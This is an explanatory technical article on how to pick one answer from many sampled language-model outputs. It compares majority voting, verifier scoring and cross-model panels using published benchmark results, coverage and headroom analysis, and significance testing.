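# Choosing among sampled AI answers: majority voting, verifier scoring and their combinations

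## Picking one answer from many samples: voting and scoring

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question many times. Developers use this variation to get better results from an existing model by generating many attempts at a problem and returning only one. This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a model answers rather than during training. It helps only if there is a way to pick a good attempt from the set. Voting methods return the final answer that the most attempts reached. Scoring methods use a second model, or a program such as a test suite, to rate each attempt and return the one with the highest rating.

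### How one prompt yields a pool

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z_i$, the logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose one token's logit exceeds another's by 1. At $T=1$ the first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second; at $T=0.5$ it is 7.4 times as likely, and at $T=2$ only 1.6 times. As $T$ falls to zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, so the model writes the same text on every run. Above zero the runs differ, and one different token early in a solution can change the rest of it. The pool is the set of $N$ answers sampled for one prompt.

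Temperature also affects which problems have a correct answer in the pool. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 solutions per problem from small open models at each of twelve temperatures. On the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the model Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the problems at least once at a temperature of 0.6, and 73.3% across all temperatures. It solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Increasing the number of samples at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312, however, solved no additional problems once the researchers had discounted lucky guesses.

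### Voting

Voting, or self-consistency, ignores the reasoning and looks only at where it ended. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each sample and returns the answer with the highest count:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, give the example of finding the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. At zero temperature, Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Voting rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more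 often than mistaken ones do.

The term "majority vote" is loose, because the winning answer may not need a majority. The evaluation in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) uses a plurality vote, which picks the most common answer even if fewer than half the samples gave it. It ignores samples with no readable answer and breaks ties at random. Under these rules, a vote needs at least three samples to be useful, because if there are only two and they disagree, the choice between them is random.

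Counting votes also requires a test of whether two answers are the same. If three samples write the correct answer as 0.75, 3/4 and 75%, a program that compares strings counts them as three different answers with one vote each, and a wrong answer with two votes wins. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared two ways of grouping answers on hard problems from MATH, a standard set of competition mathematics, with five samples per problem. Grouping by symbolic equivalence, where software checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, scored 4.67 percentage points higher than voting on tidied-up text. Out of 750 results, it corrected 39 that the text vote got wrong and got 4 wrong that the text vote got right. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026), a vote that weighted samples by a score lost 2.0 points when a cruder similarity measure replaced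 the symbolic check. Replacing the check with a coin flip lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, to about that of a single sample.

There are several alternatives to exact matching. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes a layered check that strips formatting, compares numbers within a tolerance, compares lists and matrices element by element, and falls back on symbolic algebra. A language model can also group answers by meaning. The prompt in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tells the model to treat 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as one answer and to report the most common answer. A more cautious version in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) has a model compare answers in pairs, merges the matches into groups, and accepts a winner only if it has at least five of eight votes. Two correct computer programs rarely match character for character, so programs are run on the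 same inputs and grouped if they produce the same outputs. Hu names MBR-Exec and AlphaCode, both from 2022, as early systems that selected or clustered programs in similar ways. Wang and colleagues noted that voting could in principle extend to free text, given a good measure of whether two texts agree or contradict each other.

None of these tests helps when a question has several correct answers that really differ. Votes for the correct answers are then split, and a popular wrong answer can win. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) reports this on questions about cause and effect. In 31 of 90 combinations of model set-up and question type, a vote over eight samples was less accurate than taking the first sample. On two datasets of yes-or-no questions, where votes for valid answers cannot split, voting stayed within two points of a rule that checked each answer for validity.

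### Scoring

Checking each answer on its own is the job of a verifier, which here means anything that scores or judges a sample without seeing the reference answer. Best-of-$N$ returns the single sample $y_i$ to which the verifier gives the highest score $r(y_i)$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} r(y_i)$$

Verifiers come in several forms. An outcome reward model is trained on examples with right and wrong final answers, and gives a whole solution one score. A process reward model scores each step of the solution, and a formula such as the product combines the step scores into one number. A generative verifier writes a critique before giving its verdict. A judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. For code, a test suite can serve as the verifier by running each program and recording which tests it passes.

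Best-of-$N$ doesn't need to check whether two answers are the same, so it works for essays as well as arithmetic. Its weakness is that the result depends entirely on the top-scoring sample. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) state in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-$N$ succeeds exactly when the highest score among the correct samples exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, one correct sample is enough. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, best-of-$N$ is no better than picking a sample at random. Real reward models fall between these extremes, and best-of-$N$ fails if they score even one wrong solution above every correct one.

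### A pool on which both rules fail

Take an invented problem with eight samples, which between them reach three different final answers. The correct answer is B.

| Final answer | Samples | Verifier scores | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | No |
| B | 3 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.90 | No |

Voting returns A, which has four of the eight votes. Best-of-$N$ returns C, which has the highest score, 0.90. Both answers are wrong, although three of the eight samples are correct, so a sample picked at random would have had a 3/8 chance of being right.

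Majority voting doesn't use the verifier's low scores for all four A samples, and best-of-$N$ doesn't use the fact that seven of the eight samples disagree with C. Rules that combine the counts with the scores can recover B. Small changes to the pool can also change the outcome. Without the C sample, best-of-$N$ would have returned B, so drawing one more sample made its answer wrong. If two of the A samples had used a different notation for their answer, a vote by exact matching would have split A into two pairs and returned B by accident.

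### Coverage and headroom

The example separates two things that a single accuracy figure runs together: whether the pool contains a correct answer, and whether the rule finds it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call these coverage and precision. Coverage, also written pass@$N$, is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ samples is correct. With $n$ samples of a problem, $c$ of them correct, the standard estimate of its coverage at a smaller pool size $k$ is

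$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples, drawn from the $n$ without replacement, are all wrong. Averaging the estimate over problems gives the benchmark figure. For the invented pool, with $n=8$ and $c=3$, the estimate is 0.375 for one sample, 0.64 for two and 0.93 for four. It reaches 1 at six samples, because only five of the eight are wrong.

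Coverage, the share of cases in which the pool contains a correct answer, limits the accuracy of any rule that only selects. Hu separates selection from repair on this basis, because a method that rewrites an answer can produce one that was never in the pool. Headroom is coverage minus the accuracy of the majority vote, and it is the most that a better selector could add. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases and a correct answer was present in 87.7%, which leaves a headroom of 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the pool held a correct answer 43% of the time. In the other 57%, even a perfect selector would have failed.

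Some gap between coverage and voting accuracy seems to be normal. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) reports one in every setting tested, across three models and five benchmarks, with a median of 4.2 points. The gap can also be much larger. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per MATH problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for 2024. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the best of their selection methods, which included voting and reward models, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Part of that 57-point gap is probably not worth trying to close, because coverage on mathematics counts any correct final answer, including the lucky guesses that Wu and colleagues found in very large pools. Where a proof checker or a good test suite can verify every sample, choosing the right one is mostly no longer a problem, and higher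 coverage directly means more solved problems.

### Where the rules came from

Scoring came first, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained a verifier on solutions labelled only by whether they reached the right final answer. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7 and returned the one with the highest score. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell. The researchers suspected that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

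Five months later, in March 2022, Wang and colleagues at Google tested majority voting, which needs no verifier. Taking the most common answer among 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution did no better, at 74.1%. The best earlier result, 55%, came from a 175-billion-parameter model with a trained verifier. PaLM-540B passed that figure with a single answer, so the comparison does not show that voting beats scoring. Voting helped the weaker 20-billion-parameter UL2 only a little, raising its accuracy from 4.1% to 7.3%.

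In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, another OpenAI paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared voting and verifier scoring on the same pools of samples. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and used them to train a process reward model built on GPT-4. Choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, the model solved 78.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH. It beat both voting and an outcome reward model at every pool size, and its lead grew with the pool. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, with 100 samples each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and voting 61.3%. The outcome model's small lead over voting came entirely from the AMC competition papers, and voting did better on the three Advanced Placement exams.

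Lightman and colleagues also show that scoring can select a correct answer that appears in very few samples, which voting can hardly ever do. On one trigonometry problem, about 0.1% of the attempts were correct, or roughly two samples in 1,860, and the process model ranked a correct one first. They chose that case as a showpiece, so it is little evidence of how often this happens. Human step labels are expensive, and later work looked for replacements. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, which labels a step automatically by how often continuations from it reach the known answer.

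Scoring has not kept a clear lead since. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 samples per problem on the 2025 AIME. Voting got 66.6%, and best-of-$N$ with a small reward model got 60.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, best-of-$N$ was ahead by 0.4 points. The small reward model added about 2% to the computation spent on sampling, whereas a generative verifier that checked each solution once used over 50% more computation than generating the solutions did. Anyone who builds such a system must therefore decide which rule to use for a given task, pool of samples and computation budget.

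## Measuring what a selection rule could gain

Before building a selection rule, a developer can find out how much any rule could add by using a development set of problems that have known answers and resemble the ones the system will face. The developer samples $N$ answers to each problem, saves them, and computes the accuracy of a single sample, the accuracy of the vote, and coverage. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses the term backfire for cases where the vote is less accurate than a single sample. The same paper tests whether agreement among the samples or the model's token-level uncertainty could identify, without known answers, which problems are worth voting on. Neither could, so there is no obvious substitute for known answers.

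### Four groups of problems

The next step is to sort the problems by how the correct answer did in the vote. On some problems no sample is correct, so no selector can help. On others the correct answer is present but a wrong one has more votes, and a good verifier could gain the most here. Sometimes the correct answer ties for the lead, so the vote can only guess among the tied answers, and even a weak signal would improve on that. On the rest the correct answer leads, and overruling the vote can only do harm.

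In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) made this breakdown for MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH. They used nine samples per problem, with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table combines the shares they report with figures calculated from their error counts.

| Share of MATH-500 problems | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
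| --- | --- | --- |
| Never solved | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Solved but outvoted | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Tied for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Correct answer leads | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Single-sample accuracy | 68.2% | 64.4% |
| Vote accuracy | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Coverage | 78.2% | 79.4% |

For both models, the never-solved group is about three times the size of the outvoted group. A perfect selector would raise gpt-4.1-mini from 70.8% to 78.2%, leaving most of its errors uncorrected. Li and Long capped every solution at 1,024 tokens, and the average solution used nearly 600, so some of the never-solved problems probably just needed more tokens. Raising that limit first would take less effort than building a verifier.

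It also helps to record how many votes the correct answer lost by. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studies workflow planning, where a model must choose tools and put the steps in order. Under one sampling procedure, voting over GPT-4o-mini's samples chose a wrong plan on 18 tasks for which the pool contained a correct one. The correct plan was within two votes of the winner on only one of those tasks, so a few extra samples would rarely have changed the result.

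### The most a selector can gain or lose

A selector must return an answer from the pool. If all the samples agree, it returns the same answer as the vote. If no sample is correct, it is wrong whatever it picks. Its accuracy can therefore differ from the vote's on only two kinds of problem. Let $F$ be the number of problems where the vote is wrong but some sample is right, and $B$ the number where the vote is right but the samples disagree. Over $m$ problems, the change in accuracy $\Delta$ satisfies

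$$-\frac{B}{m} \le \Delta \le \frac{F}{m}$$

The upper limit is the headroom. In terms of the four groups, $F$ counts the outvoted problems plus the ties that the vote got wrong. $B$ counts the problems where the correct answer leads but isn't unanimous, plus the ties that the vote got right.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) derived this bound in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* and reported the counts needed to calculate both sides. They drew four samples per problem from small open models, using original and altered versions of problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench (questions from India's engineering entrance exam).

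| Benchmark | Largest possible loss | Largest possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 15.8 points | 6.1 points |
| MATH-500 | 19.5 points | 12.4 points |
| JEEBench | 18.5 points | 17.9 points |

On GSM8K, a selector could lose more than twice as much as it could gain. One that picked at random among the distinct answers would lose about 6 points. A verifier is much more worth trying on JEEBench, where the majority vote is usually wrong when the samples disagree.

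### Comparing two rules fairly

Every rule should choose from the same saved pools of answers, with the same test of whether two answers match. If each rule gets fresh samples, a difference in accuracy may come partly from the samples. With shared pools, the only evidence about which of two rules is better comes from the problems that one gets right and the other gets wrong. When a new rule is compared with majority voting, a fix is a problem that the vote gets wrong and the new rule gets right, and a break is the reverse. The change in accuracy is fixes minus breaks, divided by the number of problems.

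Reporting only that difference can hide how often a selector replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selectors only on prompts with both right and wrong samples, because all selectors score the same on the others. On GSM8K, its verifier got 76.5% of these prompts right and voting got 75.4%. But on the prompts where the majority was correct, the verifier scored 92.7% and voting scored 99.7%. The verifier made up for those losses on prompts where the majority was wrong, which may be a bad trade if users already rely on the correct answers it replaces.

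The exact McNemar test checks whether the fixes outnumber the breaks by more than luck would explain. If neither rule is better, each problem on which they differ in correctness is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin flip. With $f$ fixes and $b$ breaks, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{2^{f+b}} \sum_{i=\max(f,b)}^{f+b} \binom{f+b}{i}\right)$$

Suppose a verifier makes 8 fixes and 2 breaks. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, this would be like getting eight heads in ten coin flips. Ten flips have 1,024 possible outcomes, of which $45 + 10 + 1 = 56$ have eight or more heads. Doubling 56/1,024 for a two-sided test gives $p = 0.11$, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six fixes and no breaks give the same net gain, but with $p = 0.03$.

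Agrawal and colleagues counted fixes and breaks on MATH-500 for Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model reads its own samples and picks the most consistent one. It made 34 fixes and 30 breaks, a gain of 0.4 points that is indistinguishable from chance ($p = 0.71$). A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the same samples and made 99 fixes and 5 breaks. That is 94 net fixes out of a possible 121, or 78% of the headroom.

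The test assumes that the problems are independent. Agrawal and colleagues ran each problem and an altered version of it through two or three models, so one problem could count several times. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis by resampling whole source problems. The number of distinct problems matters for the same reason. When Ma and Zhang required all eight extra responses to agree before overruling a vote, the method that overruled votes most often did so on only eight distinct questions.

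Pairing the comparisons also greatly reduces the labelling needed. Li and Long showed that a nine-sample vote beat a single sample from Qwen on MATH-500 after 397 problems. They estimate that they would have needed about 9,400 problems if they had waited for the separate error bars on the two accuracies to stop overlapping.

Trying many rules and reporting the best creates another problem, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Li and Long tested 25 combinations of prompt, temperature, sample count and stopping rule on GSM8K. They picked the best on 150 problems and computed a standard 95% upper limit on its error rate. Across 3,000 random splits, the error on the remaining problems exceeded that limit 22.5% of the time, not 5%. Fresh problems for the final check would avoid this. Li and Long instead offer a wider limit that stays valid however the developer picks the winner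 and whenever testing stops. For $M$ candidates given equal weight in advance, and $n$ labelled problems, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error $L$ and the measured error $\hat{L}$ satisfy

$$\hat{L}\ln\frac{\hat{L}}{L} + (1-\hat{L})\ln\frac{1-\hat{L}}{1-L} \le \frac{\ln M + \ln\left(2\sqrt{n}\,n(n+1)/\delta\right)}{n}$$

Because $M$ enters only through its logarithm, testing more candidates raises the limit only slightly, but the limit is loose. With four candidates and 659 GSM8K problems, it guaranteed an error below 10.9% for a rule that got 3.9% of the held-out problems wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of comparisons.

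The comparison should also include total compute. The judge in Agrawal and colleagues' study added 21% to the token count on GSM8K and 69% on JEEBench. They did not test how well the system would have done if it had used those tokens for extra votes, or how well the judge would have done by answering the original questions itself. Ma and Zhang ran the second test with a stronger helper model. A 16-sample vote from their weakest model scored 69.6%. Letting Qwen3-30B overrule that vote when at least five of its eight new responses agreed raised the score to 83.6%. Voting on those eight responses alone scored 84.0%, so including the weaker model's 16 samples did not improve accuracy.

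### A case study: AIMO 3

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), a Kaggle competition, set 50 problems of up to International Mathematical Olympiad difficulty, each with a whole-number answer. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on a single GPU within the five-hour limit. The system sampled eight solutions per problem at a temperature of 1.0, let each one run Python code, and stopped early if four agreed. The vote gave more weight to samples with higher model confidence. Over 21 runs, this baseline averaged 39.3 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a best score of 42.

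Nitarach then gave the samples different prompts to make their errors less alike, such as starting from small cases, working backwards, or classifying the problem first. Three mixtures of prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. Using one of the new prompts for all eight samples scored between 36 and 39. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. None of these schemes reliably beat the baseline. Changing the model had a much larger effect. gpt-oss-20b, also with eight samples, averaged 31.0 over three runs. Giving it 32 samples lowered the score to 26, because each sample had less time.

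The gap of eight problems between the models is much too large to be noise. The evidence on prompts is weaker, because most variants ran only once and each run drew new samples. A single score of 40 against a baseline of 39.3 ± 1.7 could hide a gain or a loss of a problem or two. Nitarach's explanation for the failure, that the samples' errors were already uncorrelated, has no support in the data. It rests on 19 estimates of correlation, all negative. If $v$ of $N$ samples are correct and $\hat{p} = v/N$, the formula used simplifies to

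$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat{p}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The number of correct samples cancels out. Every problem with eight samples gets −0.143, whatever the model did.

According to the organisers' analysis, coverage for gpt-oss-120b was about 45.5 problems at 20 samples, with a 95% interval of 43 to 48, and about 49 at 100 samples. Nitarach puts the gap between voting and coverage at six problems and attributes it to selection. The gap is 3.5 problems for the best run and 6.2 for the average run. Some of it isn't a selection failure, because a pool of 20 samples contains correct answers that a pool of eight does not. Measuring how much better selection could gain would require the coverage of the same eight-sample pools that the votes used.

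In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), another competitor, says that coverage at 20 samples could reach 47, the score needed for the grand prize, but that no entrant achieved that score. Nakago also argues that luck strongly affected the final ranking, because risky time management lowered the average score but widened the spread, and with many entrants the top places went to lucky runs of risky systems.

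### Small and saturated benchmarks

Many papers compare rules on one year's AIME, which has 30 problems. Under the McNemar test, a rule that fixes five answers and breaks none gets $p = 0.06$, so it needs at least six fixes, or 20 points on such a set, to show a significant gain. Ma and Zhang measured 9.3 points of headroom on competition problems, which is about three problems in 30, so even a perfect selector would fail the test.

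*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has a panel of different models choose among the samples, and reports gains on the 2024 AIME of 6.6, 13.3 and 20.0 points with pools of 4, 8 and 12. These gains correspond to two, four and six problems. If the panel turned no correct answers into wrong ones, the p-values are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.03, so only the largest gain is distinguishable from chance.

A larger benchmark doesn't help if models already solve nearly all of it. gpt-oss-20b finished eight problems behind gpt-oss-120b on AIMO 3, but on the 2025 AIME with tools, OpenAI measured 98.7% for the smaller model and 97.9% for the larger one. When Agrawal and colleagues ran three larger models on GSM8K, the vote scored 96.9% and coverage was 99.0%. The samples disagreed in only 88 of 1,170 cases, and a selector could have fixed 24 of them. Althoubi found that switching on a model's reasoning mode leaves 2.7 times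 fewer problems where the choice among answers matters. Benchmarks will therefore stop being useful for comparing selectors sooner than for comparing models.

The headroom gives a rough estimate of how many problems the test set needs. If the headroom is 9.3 points and a rule captures half of it without breaking any correct answers, a set of about 130 problems should produce the minimum of six fixes on average. If the rule does break some correct answers, the set needs to be larger.

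## Voting: when agreement finds the right answer and when it repeats a shared error

A majority vote can fail for two reasons on a problem that the model sometimes solves. There may be too few samples to show which answer the model gives most often, or that answer may be wrong. Drawing more samples helps in the first case, but in the second it makes the vote more likely to return the wrong answer.

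### Convergence on the most frequent answer

Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a single sample ends in answer $a$. As the pool grows, the share of samples giving each answer approaches $p(a)$, so the vote settles on the answer with the highest probability, the mode. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, prove this for any model with a finite number of possible answers and no tie for first place. The proof works in the same way whether the mode is right or wrong. What decides the outcome is the gap between the correct answer $a^*$ and its strongest rival:

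$$D = p(a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a)$$

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 55% of the time. A vote returns that answer with probability 55% for one sample, 63% for 11, 84% for 101 and 99.9% for 1,001. These figures are the vote's accuracy if the answer is correct ($D$ = 0.1) and its error rate if the answer is wrong ($D$ = −0.1). In the second case, a single sample would be more accurate than a larger vote.

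On a whole benchmark, voting accuracy therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) measured this plateau for several open models. On the 2025 AIME, gpt-oss-120b scored 78.9% with one sample and levelled off at 90.0% with voting. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, it rose from 33.8% to 50.0%, and more votes would not have helped with the other half.

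### How many samples a vote needs

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, worked out how the necessary pool size depends on $D$ when $D$ is positive. To return the correct answer with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$N_{\text{vote}} \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{D^2}, \qquad N_{\text{best-of-}N} \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{D}$$

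Voting needs $N$ well above $1/D^2$ because it has to detect a small difference between two noisy counts. The correct answer's expected lead grows as $ND$, while the random variation in that lead grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so the lead stands out once $ND$ is well above $\sqrt{N}$. Best-of-$N$ only has to find one correct sample. The correct answer has a probability of at least $D$, so all $N$ samples miss it with a probability of at most $(1-D)^N$.

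For $D = 0.1$ and 95% reliability, the formulas give about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-$N$. These numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but the number actually needed depends on more than the gap. If the two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, voting needs about 270 samples and best-of-$N$ needs four. If the probabilities are 20% and 10%, with the rest spread over rare answers, voting needs about 90 and best-of-$N$ needs 14.

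The result for best-of-$N$ assumes a verifier that scores the correct answer above every other. Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption loses no generality, because when $D$ is positive the model's own probability $p(a)$ is such a score. But nobody knows $p(a)$ in advance, and voting is itself a way to estimate it from samples. The theorem in effect compares voting with coverage, so it is little guide to how voting compares with an actual reward model. Komiyama and colleagues ran that comparison on the 2025 AIME, with pools of five answers from gpt-oss-20b. Voting scored 85.4%, the better of two judge set-ups 82.9%, and three reward models about 80% each. A random pick scored 76.3%, and coverage was 91.0%.

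When $D$ is negative, no number of votes makes the majority reliable, but a perfect verifier can still pick the correct answer if it appears in the pool even once. If the correct answer has a probability of 10% and a single wrong answer has the other 90%, a pool of 29 samples has a 95% chance of containing the correct answer, but the majority vote will almost certainly be wrong.

The gap also differs from problem to problem, so a fixed pool wastes samples on easy questions. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once a Bayesian estimate gives a high enough probability that the leading answer is the true mode. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, an average of three samples per problem matched a fixed pool of ten, and about ten matched a fixed pool of 100. The method does not check whether the mode is correct.

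### Strong agreement on wrong answers

A large majority is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models. At least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on 77% of the GPQA cases, and the vote was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of cases, and its vote was wrong in 36% of those.

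The gpt-4.1 figure probably overstates the problem for models that reason at length. The prompts did not ask gpt-4.1 for step-by-step reasoning, and when the participants did ask gpt-4.1-mini for it, the error rate among high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Agreement was also more informative on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can spread over far more values than GPQA's four options allow.

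### Asking several models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, a different model may not. *LLMs as a Jury*, the panel study whose AIME gains were described earlier, tests this on a fixed pool of 12 solutions from Qwen3-235B. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solve the problem once without seeing the pool. Each pooled solution gets one point for each of these models that reached the same answer, and the solution with the most points wins. A vote among the pooled solutions breaks ties.

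The study also ran four trained reward models on the same solutions: two process reward models, one outcome reward model and one generative verifier. In a further comparison, Qwen3-235B scored its own solutions from 0 to 10.

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 95.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B scoring itself | 93.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
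| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process) | 92.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process) | 94.6% | 32.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM (outcome) | 95.6% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B (generative) | 93.6% | 26.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Cross-model panel | 96.6% | 35.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 53.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

The panel came first or tied for first on all four benchmarks. Its lead over AceMath on MATH-500 could be chance ($p = 0.14$), as could its lead over the majority vote on GPQA. On the three other benchmarks, where the study did not run the reward models, the panel beat the majority vote by 7.2 points on OlympiadBench, 2.4 on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test with ten options per question) and 0.5 on GSM8K.

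*LLMs as a Jury* attributes the gain to errors that coincide less often. It measures the correlation between two solvers' records of right and wrong answers, which is 1 if they fail on exactly the same problems and 0 if their failures are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. The drop from 0.52 to 0.47 is unreliable because the Qwen models had the lower correlation on three of the five benchmarks, and the average depends heavily on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

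A correlation of 0.47 is still high. According to a formula in *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of $n$ voters with correlation $\gamma$ varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. Four models with a correlation of 0.47 count as 1.7 independent voters, and adding more such models could never raise that above 2.1. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten.

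### The floor of unanimous errors

Sometimes every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer, and nothing in the votes then reveals the mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* derives how often this should happen from four numbers. They are the panel size $M$, the average accuracy $a$, the error correlation $\rho$, and the shared-mistake rate $s$, which is the probability that a model that errs gives the one popular wrong answer:

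$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models are wrong. It assumes that each problem has its own chance $q$ of being solved, the same for every model, and that the models succeed or fail independently given $q$. Across problems, $q$ follows a Beta distribution with mean $a$. A high $\rho$ makes $k$ small, so there are more problems that nearly every model solves or nearly every model gets wrong. The factor $s^M$ is the probability that all the models give the same answer when all are wrong.

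For three models with an accuracy of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.5 and a shared-mistake rate of 0.5, $k = 1$ and the three fractions are 0.3/1, 1.3/2 and 2.3/3. Their product is 0.1495, so all three models are wrong on about 15% of problems. Multiplying by $0.5^3 = 0.125$ gives a floor of 1.9%. With independent errors, all three would be wrong on $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of problems and the floor would be 0.3%.

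The floor counts only unanimous errors, but the majority can also be wrong when the models disagree. In this example, the popular wrong answer gets $(1-q)/2$ of the votes on average, so the correct answer is the most likely one only where $q$ is above 1/3. Under the Beta distribution, 19% of problems fall below that point. Majority voting would still get those problems wrong with more models, although a smaller share of the errors would be unanimous.

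The four models were unanimously wrong on none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of MATH-500, 3.0% of GPQA, 4.0% of OlympiadBench and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. Mathematics is therefore not generally free of shared errors, as the OlympiadBench results show, and with only 60 problems, the true AIME rate could be as high as about 5%. The formula above predicts 41% for MMLU-Pro, which is far too high, because it allows only one popular wrong answer. A version that allows several predicts 15.5%.

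The 3.0% on GPQA is six questions out of 198. Two were grading mistakes where the panel's answer was correct but formatted differently. On a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real shared errors. On one, about a particle accelerator, every model made the same modelling assumption and got 2,500 revolutions, while the reference answer is 3,536.

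### Testing the panel result

OlympiadBench, with 674 problems, is better evidence than the AIME sets, which have only 30 each. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the pool of answers instead, the panel beat voting on OlympiadBench by 4.8 points, too large a difference to be chance.
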